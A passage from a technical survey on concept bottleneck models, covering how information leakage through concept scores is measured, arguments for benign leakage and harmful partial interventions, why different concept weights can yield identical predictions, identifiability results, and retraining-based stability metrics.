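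The probe had somewhat of an advantage over the model's final layer, since it used a whole grid of activations per dimension while the final layer used only their average. But the final layer's weights were also misleading, because they were 0.874 and 0.056 on the two dimensions even though being a 1 and being a 2 matter equally to this task.

### Measuring leakage

Concept accuracy is a poor guide to leakage. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) trained two bottlenecks on pictures of simple solid objects, one with λ = 0.1 and the other with λ = 0.01. Both predicted every concept and every class correctly. When the predicted concepts were all replaced with their true values, the model with λ = 0.1 still predicted every class correctly, but the one with λ = 0.01 fell 67 points short of what a final layer can achieve with true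 concepts. Parisini and colleagues call this shortfall the intervention score. In their view, a large shortfall always indicates leakage, but a model without one may still leak.

An older measure, the oracle impurity score, is meant to detect inter-concept leakage directly. For every ordered pair of concepts, an analyst trains a small network to predict the true label of one from the model's representation of the other, and records the AUC. The analyst then repeats this using the other concept's true label instead of its representation. The score summarises the difference between the two sets of AUCs on a scale from 0 to 1.

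Parisini and colleagues found that this measure doesn't cover task leakage. Because it involves training new networks, repeated measurements of the same model often vary too much to separate a leaky model from a cleaner one. The measure was also well above zero for hard bottlenecks, which pass only yes-or-no values to a final layer trained on true labels. They regard these models as free of leakage by construction. That is questionable, because the "grey tail" detector that follows the wings would still leak 0.32 bits about them even if it output only yes or no, though a final layer trained on true labels would have had no chance to learn to exploit the leak.

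Their replacements follow the definitions more closely. Writing H for entropy, the total uncertainty about a quantity, the concepts-task leakage of concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

where ĉᵢ is the predicted score and cᵢ the true label. A value of 0.2 means that the score resolves an extra 20% of the uncertainty about the class. The interconcept leakage score does the same for pairs of concepts, comparing the information that two predicted scores share with the information that their true labels share. Both came out close to zero for hard bottlenecks.

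Across six synthetic datasets, concepts-task leakage had a correlation of 0.54 to 0.84 with the intervention score, higher than that of the oracle impurity score on every dataset. Interconcept leakage had a slightly lower correlation than the oracle impurity score on three of the six, although Parisini and colleagues describe both of their measures as systematically better.

They used these measures to look for causes of leakage. Leakage fell as λ rose but never reached zero, and it was greater for unbounded scores than for probabilities. Removing about a third of the concepts increased it in eight of nine comparisons, and giving a linear final layer a task that isn't linear in the concepts increased it in seven of nine.

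Leakage is harder to measure in the vectors of concept embedding models. Estimates of mutual information become biased as the number of dimensions grows, so the value for a yes-or-no label can't fairly be subtracted from the value for a 16-dimensional vector. Parisini and colleagues therefore reported the vectors' information without subtracting the labels'. As they raised λ, each vector became more informative about its own concept and also about the others. This is good evidence of inter-concept leakage, because the true concepts in these datasets were almost independent. The evidence for task leakage is weaker, because a faithful concept vector should carry some information about the class. It consists mainly of plots in which the vectors for a yes-or-no concept form clusters by class, although two clusters would be enough to represent the concept.

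A measure that takes one score at a time can miss a message spread over several. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, consider all the scores together:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

This is how much the predicted scores reduce uncertainty about the class for someone who already knows all the true concept labels. To estimate it, they train one classifier on the true labels and another on the true labels plus the scores, and compare how well each predicts the class. On artificial data with 30 known levels of leakage, the estimate mostly fell when the true leakage did. But it depended heavily on the type of classifier, and in their smallest setting it was sometimes negative, which is impossible for a quantity of information. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, was the most reliable. Their only check on trained bottlenecks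 was preliminary.

The formula also cannot detect leakage when the true concepts determine the class, because the scores can then add no further information about the class. In the standard version of CUB, each species has its own concept profile, so the measure must be zero however much any single score leaks.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* uses a simpler test. It takes the concepts least relevant to the task and compares how well their predicted and true values predict the class. True values of irrelevant concepts should be nearly useless, so a large advantage for the predicted values suggests leakage. The experiment with the missing fours and fives is the limiting case, with a gap of 19 points. The test covers only the least relevant concepts, but users mostly want to read the weights on the more relevant ones.

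### The case for benign leakage

Most of this work assumes that leakage is bad. Espinosa Zarlenga argued in 2026 that this is wrong for most practical uses.

His argument assumes that real concept lists are incomplete, so that even if every listed concept were known, the image would contain more information about the class. This assumption is well supported, since annotating concepts is expensive, nobody can foresee every concept a task will need, and models that get their lists from language models still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks.

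A model without leakage therefore cannot be more accurate than its concept list allows. To measure how much accuracy this limit can take away, he kept a random quarter of the concept groups in CUB, which left 22 of the 112 concepts. An independent bottleneck, his example of a model with minimal leakage, identified 47.6% of the birds. A hybrid bottleneck, which adds 500 neurons with no assigned meaning to the 22 concept scores, identified 73.3%.

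He also cites user studies to argue that people will not accept a large loss of accuracy for interpretability, so a useful concept-based model has to let some information bypass the concepts. This step is less secure than the others, since a hospital might prefer a model that it can check, or conclude, as Parisini and colleagues advise, that a task with an incomplete list of concepts doesn't suit a concept-based model.

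The remaining question is whether leakage can be harmless. Espinosa Zarlenga calls it benign if the representation of each concept splits into a part that an expert overwrites when she intervenes and a residual that she leaves alone, and if two conditions hold:

- Sufficiency: the residuals contain everything that the image reveals about the class and the true concepts do not. In symbols, I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C), where R stands for the residuals and X for the image.
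- Localisation: the part that the expert overwrites carries as much information about the class, given the rest of the representation, as the true label carries given the other true labels.

The "grey wing" score for the four birds fails this test, because the species is encoded in the very number that the expert replaces.

To obtain benign leakage, he adds a term to the training loss that penalises any classification errors that remain after all the predicted concepts are replaced with their true values. He proves that, under idealised assumptions, minimising this term maximises sufficiency. He only hypothesises that it also leads to localisation, because networks prefer simple solutions and keeping each concept in one place is simpler than encoding it twice. In one experiment that supports this hypothesis, he trained an ordinary network with the new term but no concept loss, treating 22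 of its neurons as if they were concept scores. Those neurons came to predict their assigned concepts with an average AUC of 0.81.

Correcting concepts improved the hybrid model's accuracy only when the term was included. Accuracy then rose with each correction and ended higher than the independent bottleneck's accuracy with all 22 true concepts. The hybrid model's concept scores were about as good as the independent model's, with AUCs of 0.937 and 0.939 respectively.

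He also compared class weights by listing, for each species, the five inputs with the largest weights in the hybrid model and in the independent one. On average, the two lists shared 4.31 inputs, compared with 4.45 for two independent models with different random seeds and 2.01 for a hybrid model trained without the term. He asks why the hybrid should not count as interpretable if the independent model does.

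One answer is that the comparison ignores everything below the top five. Even if each of the 500 unnamed neurons has a small weight, together they can still decide the prediction. They must matter a good deal, since accuracy rose by 26 points.

Critics also object that users can no longer follow the model's reasoning from its concept scores. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete list of concepts, and that a partial explanation is still useful. An incomplete list does rule out a full explanation of why the bird is a gull, but it need not rule out a full explanation of why the model predicted gull. An independent bottleneck computes its prediction from only 22 scores, so a user can retrace the computation, even though the prediction is wrong more than half the time.

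His best results also come from models that store the extra information outside the values an expert overwrites. Joint bottlenecks without such separate storage did worse in one of his further tests, which used animal photographs and only nine of 85 concepts. With the new term, they started out more accurate than independent bottlenecks but at first lost accuracy as he corrected concepts. The older worry seems right for scores that themselves carry the extra information.

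### Corrections that make predictions worse

Later the same year, Espinosa Zarlenga co-authored a paper that tested his conditions, *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026). It defines intervention harm as the increase in a model's average loss after an intervention. This is partial harm if the expert corrects only some of the concepts and endpoint harm if she corrects all of them. Partial corrections are the normal case in practice, since few users will check a hundred concepts.

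They prove that harm can be arbitrarily large even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds arbitrarily closely. The proof uses a small artificial model with two fair coin tosses, C and U, each 0 or 1. C is a named concept, U is missing from the list, and the quantity to predict is Y = C + bU, where b is a large number. The model's guess for C, written Ĉ, is wrong with a small probability p. Its residual, Z, is 1 if Ĉ and U differ and 0 if they match.

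Before any correction, the final layer can recover U perfectly by comparing Z with Ĉ, even when Ĉ is wrong. If b is 10 and both coins show 1, Y is 11. Suppose the model predicts Ĉ = 0. Then Z is 1, because Ĉ and U differ. The final layer infers that U is 1 and predicts 0 + 10 = 10, which is off by one. When the expert corrects Ĉ to 1, Z stays at 1 even though Ĉ and U now match, so the final layer wrongly infers that U is 0 and predicts 1, which is off by ten (own arithmetic).

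The correction raises the average squared error from p to b²p. With p at 0.01 and b at 10, the error rises from 0.01 to 1, although sufficiency falls short by only 0.08 of a possible 1 bit (own arithmetic). The model is wrong with probability p both before and after the correction, so only the size of its errors increases.

The theorem also contradicts the earlier paper less than it may seem. Espinosa Zarlenga had already written that no property of the representations alone can guarantee that interventions work, because their success also depends on the final layer. He claimed only that benign leakage was necessary for a model to be both accurate and open to correction. The final layer in the proof is also tuned to uncorrected inputs, without the extra training term he recommends.

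The experiments are a stronger challenge because they include that term. In the first set, Verghese and colleagues trained 10,500 small hybrid models on artificial data with five named concepts and between two and fifteen missing ones, and tried all 120 orders in which an expert could correct the five. Without any special training, 84% of the orders made the model worse at some point than it was before the first correction. The term that corrects all concepts at once removed the endpoint harm on average, but partial harm remained.

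Their remedy is a second penalty. During training, it takes a random set of concepts already set to their true values, corrects one more, and penalises the model if the task loss rises. The penalty changes only the residual and the final layer, not the concept scores, so training cannot reduce it by making the concepts less accurate. Combined with the first penalty, it cut the worst partial harm by up to 99.7%. On its own, it was less effective against endpoint harm.

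For the bird photographs they made 80 different lists of 50 concepts, trained three hybrid models on each, and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders:

| Training | Harm after all corrections | Worst partial harm | Orders with a harmful step | Accuracy without corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra term | 0.0198 | – | – | 77.94% |
| All-concepts term | −0.0019 | 0.0054 | 91.2% | 78.21% |
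| Both terms | – | 0.0004 | 51.4% | 78.11% |

The 91.2% figure includes every order in which the average loss rose by more than a hundred-millionth at any point, so the harm could be tiny. The worst partial harm, 0.0054, corresponds to a fall of about half a percent in the probability of the correct species, for example from 0.780 to 0.776 (own arithmetic). That is an average over all the test photographs, so a correction could still do serious damage for a few birds. The lists that left more of the species unexplained tended to produce more harm, as Espinosa Zarlenga's critics would expect.

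The all-concepts term raised the error of the concept scores from 0.141 to 0.156, and the second penalty lowered it only to 0.146.

Verghese and colleagues suspect that much of the partial harm comes from combinations of concept values that were absent from the final layer's training data. Correcting one concept but not a related one can create such a combination even if the concept list is complete. If a model mistakes a grey wing for a black one and an expert corrects only "grey wing", the final layer receives values for a wing that is both grey and black all over. Koh and colleagues avoided this by correcting all the wing colours together. The random orders in these experiments did not keep related concepts together, and a real expert would probably choose what to correct more carefully.

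## Why different concept weights can give the same predictions

Shortcuts and leakage are problems with what a concept score measures. Even when every concept score is correct, many different sets of class weights may predict equally well, and training may not favor one over another.

### The matrix argument

Take a model whose concept layer and final layer are both linear, such as a post-hoc concept model. Write a for the network's activations, W_c for the matrix with one concept vector in each row, and W_f for the table of class weights. Leaving out constants, the model computes

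concept scores: s = W_c a

class scores: y = W_f s = W_f W_c a

Now take any invertible matrix A with one row and one column per concept. Invertible means that another matrix, A⁻¹, undoes whatever A does. Replace W_c with A W_c, and W_f with W_f A⁻¹. The class scores become

(W_f A⁻¹)(A W_c) a = W_f (A⁻¹A) W_c a = W_f W_c a

The predictions are the same as before for every possible image. But each concept score is now a linear mixture of the old ones, and the class weights have changed to compensate.

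Suppose the gull class has weights of 2 on "grey wing" and 1 on "grey tail", and a photograph scores 0.9 and 0.5 on them. The gull total is 1.8 + 0.5 = 2.3. Now suppose A replaces the wing score with the sum of the two scores and leaves the tail score unchanged, so the photograph scores 1.4 and 0.5. The compensating weights are 2 and −1, and the total is again 2.8 − 0.5 = 2.3 (own arithmetic, here and wherever the two gull models reappear). A grey tail appears to count for "gull" in the first model and against it in the second.

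With 112 concepts, A has 12,544 entries, and almost any choice of them gives an invertible matrix. The weights can also change without affecting the predictions in a way that doesn't involve A. Adding 5 to every species' weight on "grey wing" raises all the totals for a photograph by the same amount, so the same species still has the highest total. Without a penalty on large weights, the sign of a single weight therefore means nothing by itself, and a weight can only be interpreted by comparing it with other species' weights on the same concept.

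Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, proves the same result for any hidden layer followed by a linear one, and tests it on trained networks. In a small network for handwritten digits, Cain multiplied the hidden activations by an invertible matrix and put the inverse into the classifier. Every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between the activations for two images changed by 0.13 on average. Each image's ten nearest neighbours also changed, with an average overlap of 0.72 between the old and new lists (shared neighbours divided by all those on either list). Cain takes this to mean that 28% of the neighbours changed, but with that overlap only one or two of the ten are different (own arithmetic).

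Cain chose the matrices to produce such twin models, so the experiment shows that they exist, but not that two ordinary training runs would produce models that differ this much.

### Angles between concept vectors

The cosine similarity between two concept vectors can change even if all the concept scores and class weights stay the same. Suppose the vectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a cosine of 0. Dividing the network's first activation by three and multiplying the first entry of each vector by three leaves every concept score unchanged, but the vectors become (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8. Multiplying the activation by three and dividing those entries by three gives a cosine of −0.8 instead (own arithmetic).

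Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, worked this out for recommender systems, which represent each user and each item as a vector and predict interest from the product of the two. If the training penalty applies only to the products, the dimensions can be rescaled freely. In the simplest version of the model, one rescaling makes each item similar only to itself, while another gives quite different similarities. Penalizing the user vectors and item vectors separately makes the cosine similarities unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these values measure similarity in meaning well.

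*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the problem comes from the training, not from cosine similarity itself. If training keeps every vector at length one, it constrains the angles, and the arbitrary rescaling disappears. CLIP learned to match pictures and captions by their cosine, so concept vectors taken from it benefit from this constraint. The losses that train a concept bottleneck or a concept embedding model don't constrain the angles in this way.

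### Two linear layers make one

The product W_f W_c is a single matrix, W, so one layer could compute everything the two layers do. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) call this the linearity problem and find it in both the post-hoc and the label-free designs. They argue that such a model behaves like an ordinary linear classifier on the activations, whatever concepts it lists, and support this with models built on random strings.

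That is true only if the list of concepts is long enough. With 512 activations and 512 linearly independent concept vectors, W_f can reproduce any linear classifier. With eight concepts, the final layer can use only eight directions, and the classifiers it can reproduce depend heavily on which eight they are. The post-hoc model that fell from 70% to 52% on CIFAR-100 evidently could not reproduce the original classifier.

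Tapli and colleagues' remedy is to put a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, between two linear layers in the concept encoder. If the layers have matrices U and V, the concept scores become V ReLU(U a), and the model is no longer a linear function of the activations. But V's output still goes directly into W_f, so replacing V with A V and W_f with W_f A⁻¹ gives exactly the same predictions, and the concept weights are still not uniquely determined.

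A non-linearity applied to the scores themselves allows fewer mixtures. If a ReLU stands between the concept scores and the final layer, A can in general only reorder the scores or multiply them by positive numbers, because the final layer can't undo other mixtures once the ReLU has set their negative values to zero. This rules out the sum of a wing score and a tail score, but it doesn't determine which score should be called "grey wing".

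### What concept labels can fix

Concept labels give the scores their names and usually restrict A much further. If training makes every score equal its label, a mixture of the scores must also equal the labels, so A c = c for every image in the dataset, where c is the list of the image's true labels. When the dataset contains as many linearly independent lists c as there are concepts, A must be the identity matrix, which leaves the scores unchanged. The mixed gull model violates this condition, since a bird with grey wings and a grey tail would score 2 on "grey wing".

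In the original coloured digits, the labels for "digit 2" and "colour 2" are always both 1 or both 0. Suppose the network provides one activation for the shape of a 2 and another for its colour. The "digit 2" score can be

θ × shape + (1 − θ) × colour

and it will equal the label on every image whatever θ is. With θ = 1 the detector looks at shape, with θ = 0 at colour, and with θ = 0.5 at both equally. The class weights are no better off, because only their sum affects the prediction. Weights of 3 and 0 on the two concepts, 0 and 3, or 10 and −7 all add 3 to the total for a 2.

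In exact algebra, a single 2 in the wrong colour would determine θ, since only θ = 1 gives it the right digit label. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) likewise point out in *From Isolation to Entanglement* that no method can separate two completely correlated concepts in a language model without further assumptions, but that a couple of examples in which they differ are enough in principle.

In practice, labels contain errors, and a few exceptions have little effect on the loss. In ordinary regression on two concepts with correlation r, the variance of each fitted weight is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be if the concepts were uncorrelated. This formula gives a factor of about 3.8 for the invented birds, where the correlation is 0.86, and about 50 for a correlation of 0.99.

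Mueller and colleagues measured something similar for detectors. They generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject, controlled how often two of the values occurred together, and trained linear classifiers on the activations of two small language models. The classifiers tracked their own concepts equally well at correlations up to about 0.5, and less well above that.

A post-hoc model without concept labels can also fix A by freezing a W_c taken from another dataset or from CLIP. But if there are more concepts than activations, the class weights are still not unique. With 1,000 concepts and 512 activations, the concept scores vary in at most 512 independent directions, so each class's weights can change in at least 488 independent directions without affecting the class's score (own arithmetic).

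### An example with four concepts

Different concept weights can give the same predictions even if no two concepts always occur together. A small example that Raman and colleagues built to test their stability measure shows how. It has two inputs, each either low or high. Both are low a third of the time, both are high a third of the time, and otherwise one is low and the other high. The calculations below are this report's own and assume that the two mixed cases are equally likely, at 1/6 each.

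The four concepts are "first low", "first high", "second low" and "second high". The model predicts whether at least one input is low and whether at least one is high. Raman and colleagues represent each concept by its two weights, one for each prediction.

Exactly two concepts are present in every case, so the prediction is a sum of two weights. No set of weights gets the first task exactly right. The totals for "both low" and "both high" together use all four weights once, and so do the totals for the two mixed cases. The two sums must therefore be equal, but the correct answers add up to 1 + 0 in one pair and 1 + 1 in the other. Least squares spreads this mismatch of 1 as cheaply as it can, by adding 1/6 to the totals for "both low" and "both high" and taking 1/3 off each mixed total:

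| Case | Probability | At least one low? | Least-squares total | One way to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both low | 1/3 | 1 | 7/6 | 7/12 + 7/12 |
| Both high | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/12 + 1/12 |
| First low, second high | 1/6 | 1 | 2/3 | 7/12 + 1/12 |
| First high, second low | 1/6 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/12 + 7/12 |

With a cut-off of 1/2, every answer is right. The weights that produce these totals are 7/12, 1/12, 7/12 and 1/12, in the order the concepts were listed. For the second task, low and high swap roles, and the weights are 1/12, 7/12, 1/12 and 7/12.

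Least squares determines the totals but not the weights. The first input is always either low or high, so exactly one of the first two concepts is present, and the same goes for the last two. Adding a constant to the first two weights and subtracting it from the last two therefore adds and removes the same amount in every case. Here are the original weights and two alternatives. Each pair gives a concept's weight for "at least one low" and then for "at least one high":

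| Concept | No shift | Constants −1/4 and +1/4 | Constants +1/4 and −1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First low | (7/12, 1/12) | (1/3, 1/3) | (5/6, −1/6) |
| First high | (1/12, 7/12) | (−1/6, 5/6) | (1/3, 1/3) |
| Second low | (7/12, 1/12) | (5/6, −1/6) | (1/3, 1/3) |
| Second high | (1/12, 7/12) | (1/3, 1/3) | (−1/6, 5/6) |

All three columns give the totals 7/6, 1/6, 2/3 and 2/3 for the first task, and 1/6, 7/6, 2/3 and 2/3 for the second. But they imply different relations between the concepts. Without a shift, "first low" has the same vector as "second low", which fits the data, since the two occur together in a third of all cases and have a correlation of 1/3. In the next column, "first low" has the same vector as "second high", although those two occur together in only a sixth of cases and have a correlation of −1/3. In the last column, "first high" has the same vector as "second low".

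The concept scores are perfect in all three models, so better detectors wouldn't settle the weights. Different weights can give the same predictions because the four possible lists of labels span only three dimensions, one fewer than the number of concepts. This happens whenever a list of concepts includes every alternative for two properties, such as every size and every wing colour. Statisticians avoid the problem by dropping one alternative from each set and measuring the others against it.

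#### Penalties and starting points

Developers often add a sparsity penalty, which grows with the sum of the absolute weights. For the first task, every constant from −1/12 to 1/12 gives the same sum, 4/3, so the penalty is the same for all of them. The weight on "second high" is zero at one end of that range, and the weight on "first high" is zero at the other. A user who prefers the model with fewer non-zero weights would conclude that one of these concepts is irrelevant, but which one would depend on how the software breaks ties.

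A penalty on squared weights does select one answer, the unshifted one. The elastic net, which Tapli and colleagues apply to their final layer, combines this penalty with one on absolute weights, so it also has a single best answer for a given set of scores. But if the scores can change, a penalty on the class weights alone has little effect, because the model can double all the scores and halve all the weights without changing its predictions.

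Without a penalty, the final weights depend on where training starts. Plain gradient descent changes the weights only by adding multiples of the label lists, and each list has exactly one 1 among the first two concepts and exactly one among the last two. Every step therefore changes the sum of the first two weights and the sum of the last two by the same amount, so the difference between the sums stays the same throughout training.

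If the weights all start at zero, training produces the weights in the unshifted column. If they start at 0, 0, 1/2 and 1/2 for the first task and at 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0 for the second, training produces the weights in the column where "first low" matches "second high". These are ordinary starting values for a layer with four inputs.

### When theory guarantees the right concepts

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. The usual standard for concepts is slightly weaker because it allows reordering and rescaling. In the matrix argument, the assumptions must therefore rule out every A except those that only reorder or rescale the scores. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) gives a general version of this, in which concepts are determined up to the transformations that are compatible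 with both the assumptions about how the concepts are distributed and the assumptions about how they produce the data.

Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, study the hardest version of the problem, in which nobody has labelled any concepts and an analyst has to find them in a frozen network. They assume that the network's activations are an invertible linear mixture of the true concepts, with as many activations as concepts. They then give conditions under which four methods recover the concepts:

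| Method | Assumption about the concepts | Further assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | Uncorrelated, with unequal variances | The network encodes them at right angles |
| Independent component analysis | Statistically independent, at most one with a bell-shaped distribution | None |
| Disjoint mechanisms | None | Each concept changes its own pixels and no others |
| Independent mechanisms | None | The concepts' effects on the image are at right angles, and their relative strengths vary between images |

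The first two methods, both classical, require scores that are uncorrelated or independent. If the true concepts are correlated, their scores don't meet this requirement, so the methods return some mixture of them that does.

Leemann and colleagues introduced the two mechanism methods for this purpose, relying instead on which parts of the picture each concept affects. If wing colour affects only the wing and tail colour only the tail, an analyst can look for directions whose scores respond to separate regions, even if grey wings and grey tails often occur together. The condition on relative strengths rules out cases such as a sky divided into left and right halves, which could be divided equally well into upper and lower halves.

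Both new methods also need what Leemann and colleagues call a faithful encoder, a network whose output changes only when the concepts in the image change.

They tested the methods on images of simple solid objects, scoring from 0 to 1 how closely each discovered direction matches one true concept. In a classifier trained without any correlation, independent component analysis, the classical method, scored 0.65 and the new disjoint method 0.37. When floor and background colour were correlated, the disjoint method did better at all three correlation strengths tested, scoring 0.39 to 0.31 at one of them. Both scores are low, so the disjoint method does not make up for most of what independent component analysis loses under correlation. In another test, the new methods' benefit disappeared once the correlation exceeded about 0.85.

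Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that most practical cases don't strictly meet their assumptions. In bird photographs, wing colour and wing pattern change the same pixels, and size changes nearly all of them. A faithful encoder is also hard to find. In the masking experiments on CUB, covering an unrelated body part changed a concept's score about as much as covering the relevant one.

Comparing classes can also help separate concepts. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, the concepts that one class has and another lacks can be separated from the other class's concepts, up to reordering. For example, comparing bird species can separate grey wings from a grey tail only if some species have one without the other.

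#### Identifying the final layer as well

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, study bottleneck models that learn both the concepts and the rule that turns them into a class. In their main example, a model sees two handwritten digits and predicts whether their sum is odd. Suppose the training pairs include every combination of odd and even except an even digit followed by an odd one. A model can then label each digit 1 if it is odd and 0 if it is even, without identifying the digit, and subtract the second label from the first. It gets every training pair right but every even–odd pair wrong. Bortolotti and colleagues call this a joint reasoning shortcut, because neither the concepts nor the rule is the intended one.

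Their theorem has three assumptions:

- The image determines the true concepts.
- The true concepts determine the class.
- The final layer never becomes more confident in its top class by hedging between two lists of concepts that lead to different classes.

If it is also true that no shortcut that assigns one definite list of concepts to each case can fit the training data, then every model that fits the data perfectly has the right concepts and the right rule, up to reordering and relabelling. The odd-sum task with digits from 0 to 4 has 64 such shortcuts if the developer supplies the rule, and about 100,000 if the model has to learn it.

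The experiments largely match the theory. When the task is to predict the sum, no shortcut exists, because a model that merged any two digits would get some sum wrong. A bottleneck trained on this task without concept labels recovered the digits almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 out of 1. When the task was only to predict whether the sum is odd, the same design still scored 0.90 on the answer but only 0.09 on the digits.

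Even with every concept labelled, a bottleneck can fail on new combinations of concepts. In the version without even–odd training pairs, a bottleneck with no concept labels scored 0.99 on familiar pairs and 0.01 on the new ones. With every digit labelled, it scored 0.97 and 0.40. Its score on the new pairs reached 0.97 only when Bortolotti and colleagues also trained the final layer directly on true concepts and their answers. They explain that full labels prevent the model from learning the wrong concepts, but the final layer can still learn the wrong rule because it can use either of two strongly correlated concepts in place of the other.

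These assumptions suit digit puzzles better than photographs. A photograph of a bird from the front may not show its tail, so the image doesn't determine all the concepts. Two patients with the same findings on an X-ray may have different diseases, so the concepts don't always determine the label either. Counting the shortcuts also requires knowing the true rule. When researchers know it, they can work out in advance whether a task is safe, but people mostly want concept explanations for tasks where nobody can write the rule down.

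### Uses that depend on the choice of weights

Models with equivalent weights make the same predictions, so for some purposes the differences between their weights don't matter. The models are equally accurate on similar data, and they give the same answers to certain "what if" questions that ask only about the difference between alternatives. For example, in all three versions of the four-concept model, changing the first input from high to low raises the total for "at least one low" by exactly 1/2.

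Other uses do depend on the weights:

- Reading off reasons. When the first input is low and the second high, the unshifted model attributes 7/12 of its total for "at least one low" to "first low" and 1/12 to "second high". The model with constants −1/4 and +1/4 attributes 1/3 to each.
- Editing the model. A user may think that a high input is no evidence that another is low, and delete the weight on "second high". The unshifted model still gets every case right. The shifted one now gives a total of 1/3 when the first input is low and the second high, and gets that case wrong.
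- Correcting a single concept. An expert who sets the "grey wing" score of the gull photograph to 1 changes the total from 2.3 to 2.5 in the first gull model and to 1.5 in the mixed one, though the two agree on every photograph that nobody corrects.
- Moving to new data. Suppose some inputs turn out to be medium, so that neither "low" nor "high" applies. If the first is low and the second medium, the unshifted model's total is 7/12, which is correct, and the shifted model's is 1/3, which is not (own arithmetic in all four cases).
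- Comparing concepts. Whether "first low" resembles "second low" or "second high" depends entirely on the constants.

The third use is safer when the expert corrects all the alternatives for a property together, as Koh and colleagues did with wing colours. In the four-concept example, this makes the three versions agree again. It wouldn't fix the mixed gull model, because that model's wing score isn't a true measure of the wing.

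Steering a model raises a related problem. Mueller and colleagues found that a simple classifier could recover all four of their concepts from sparse autoencoder features, and that most features responded to only one concept. Yet increasing or decreasing the best feature for one concept often changed several others. Recovering a concept from a set of features therefore doesn't guarantee that any one of them controls only that concept.

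Trained bottlenecks can differ in more than their concept weights. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained groups of ten models on the same concept labels and kept those within about 1.5 percentage points of a reference model in both class and concept accuracy. They listed each model's ten most important concepts and counted the different concepts across the ten lists, so complete agreement would give ten. On animal photographs, models that differed only in their random seed gave 43, and models trained to disagree gave 59. Ten lists of ten concepts, each drawn at random from the dataset's 85, would give about 61 (own arithmetic).

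One of the deliberately varied models recognised beavers mainly by what they lack, such as stripes and the ability to fly. Another relied on chewing teeth and small size.

These models don't make identical predictions on every image, and the second group shows what is possible rather than what usually happens. But the differences can matter to the people affected. In a task on photographs of faces, ten models had similar accuracy, but each recognised true cases more often in one group of people than in another. The gap ranged from 0.1 to 5.9 percentage points across the models.

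Feng and colleagues see this variety as an advantage, because a practitioner can choose the fairest model or the one whose reasons an expert finds most sensible. They also warn that it invites cherry-picking. A hospital has good reason to prefer the model with the most plausible weights, but because it selected the model for that plausibility, the plausibility is not evidence that the data support those weights.

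A fixed convention, such as always choosing the weights with the smallest sum of squares, would make the explanations repeatable. In the four-concept example, this convention also happens to pair the concepts that occur together. But anyone who applies the same convention to the same scores will get the same weights, so their agreement would not be evidence that the data favour those weights over the alternatives.

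## Stability tests: do the relations survive retraining?

Training a neural network usually starts from random weights and runs through the images in a random order, both generated from a number called the random seed. If the data determine how the concepts relate, two runs with different seeds should find the same relations. If many sets of weights fit equally well, each run may end with a different set. Retraining is therefore a natural test, and it doesn't require knowing the true rule.

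Raman and colleagues built a measure on this idea in their 2024 paper on concept bases. They compare the concept vectors of two models to see whether the same concepts lie close together in both.

### Comparing lists of neighbours

Two runs may place their vectors in quite different parts of the space, so comparing the "grey wing" vector from one run with the "grey wing" vector from another would say little. Raman and colleagues compare neighbours instead. For each concept i, they list the t concepts whose vectors lie nearest to vᵢ, do the same in the other basis, and count how many concepts appear on both lists. With k concepts, the distance between the bases B and B′ is

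δ(B, B′) = 1 − (1/k) Σᵢ |N(vᵢ) ∩ N(v′ᵢ)| / t

where N(vᵢ) is the list of neighbours of concept i. The distance is 0 if all the lists match and 1 if no two lists share anything.

Take an invented model with five bird concepts and let t be 2. To keep the distances easy to check, each vector is a single number (own arithmetic, here and wherever this example returns):

| Concept | Vector, run 1 | Two nearest, run 1 | Vector, run 2 | Two nearest, run 2 | Shared |
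|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey wing | 0 | grey tail, hooked beak | 5 | hooked beak, red throat | 1 |
| Grey tail | 1 | grey wing, hooked beak | 9 | hooked beak, grey wing | 2 |
| Hooked beak | 3 | grey tail, grey wing | 6 | grey wing, grey tail | 2 |
| Red head | 7 | red throat, hooked beak | 0 | red throat, grey wing | 1 |
| Red throat | 8 | red head, hooked beak | 2 | red head, grey wing | 1 |

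The lists share 7 of 10 places, so the distance is 0.3 and the similarity 0.7. "Grey tail" has dropped off the list for "grey wing". A birdwatcher would probably care about this change most, but it adds no more to the distance than any other.

Moving, rotating or enlarging all the vectors together does not change the lists, but stretching them in one direction can, even when the final layer compensates and every prediction stays the same.

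### Four metrics

Raman and colleagues derive four scores from this distance:

- Stability is 1 minus the average distance between bases from runs with different seeds.
- Robustness is 1 minus the distance between a basis learned from the original data and one learned from slightly altered data. They flip each concept label with a probability of 1% and add random noise to the pixels, with a standard deviation of 50. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, that is a fifth of the range, which is not all that slight.
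- Responsiveness is the distance itself, measured after wrecking the data. Every concept label becomes a coin toss and every pixel a random value, and a good basis should change.
- Faithfulness is 1 minus the distance between the model's basis and a reference basis that records how each concept affects the predicted classes.

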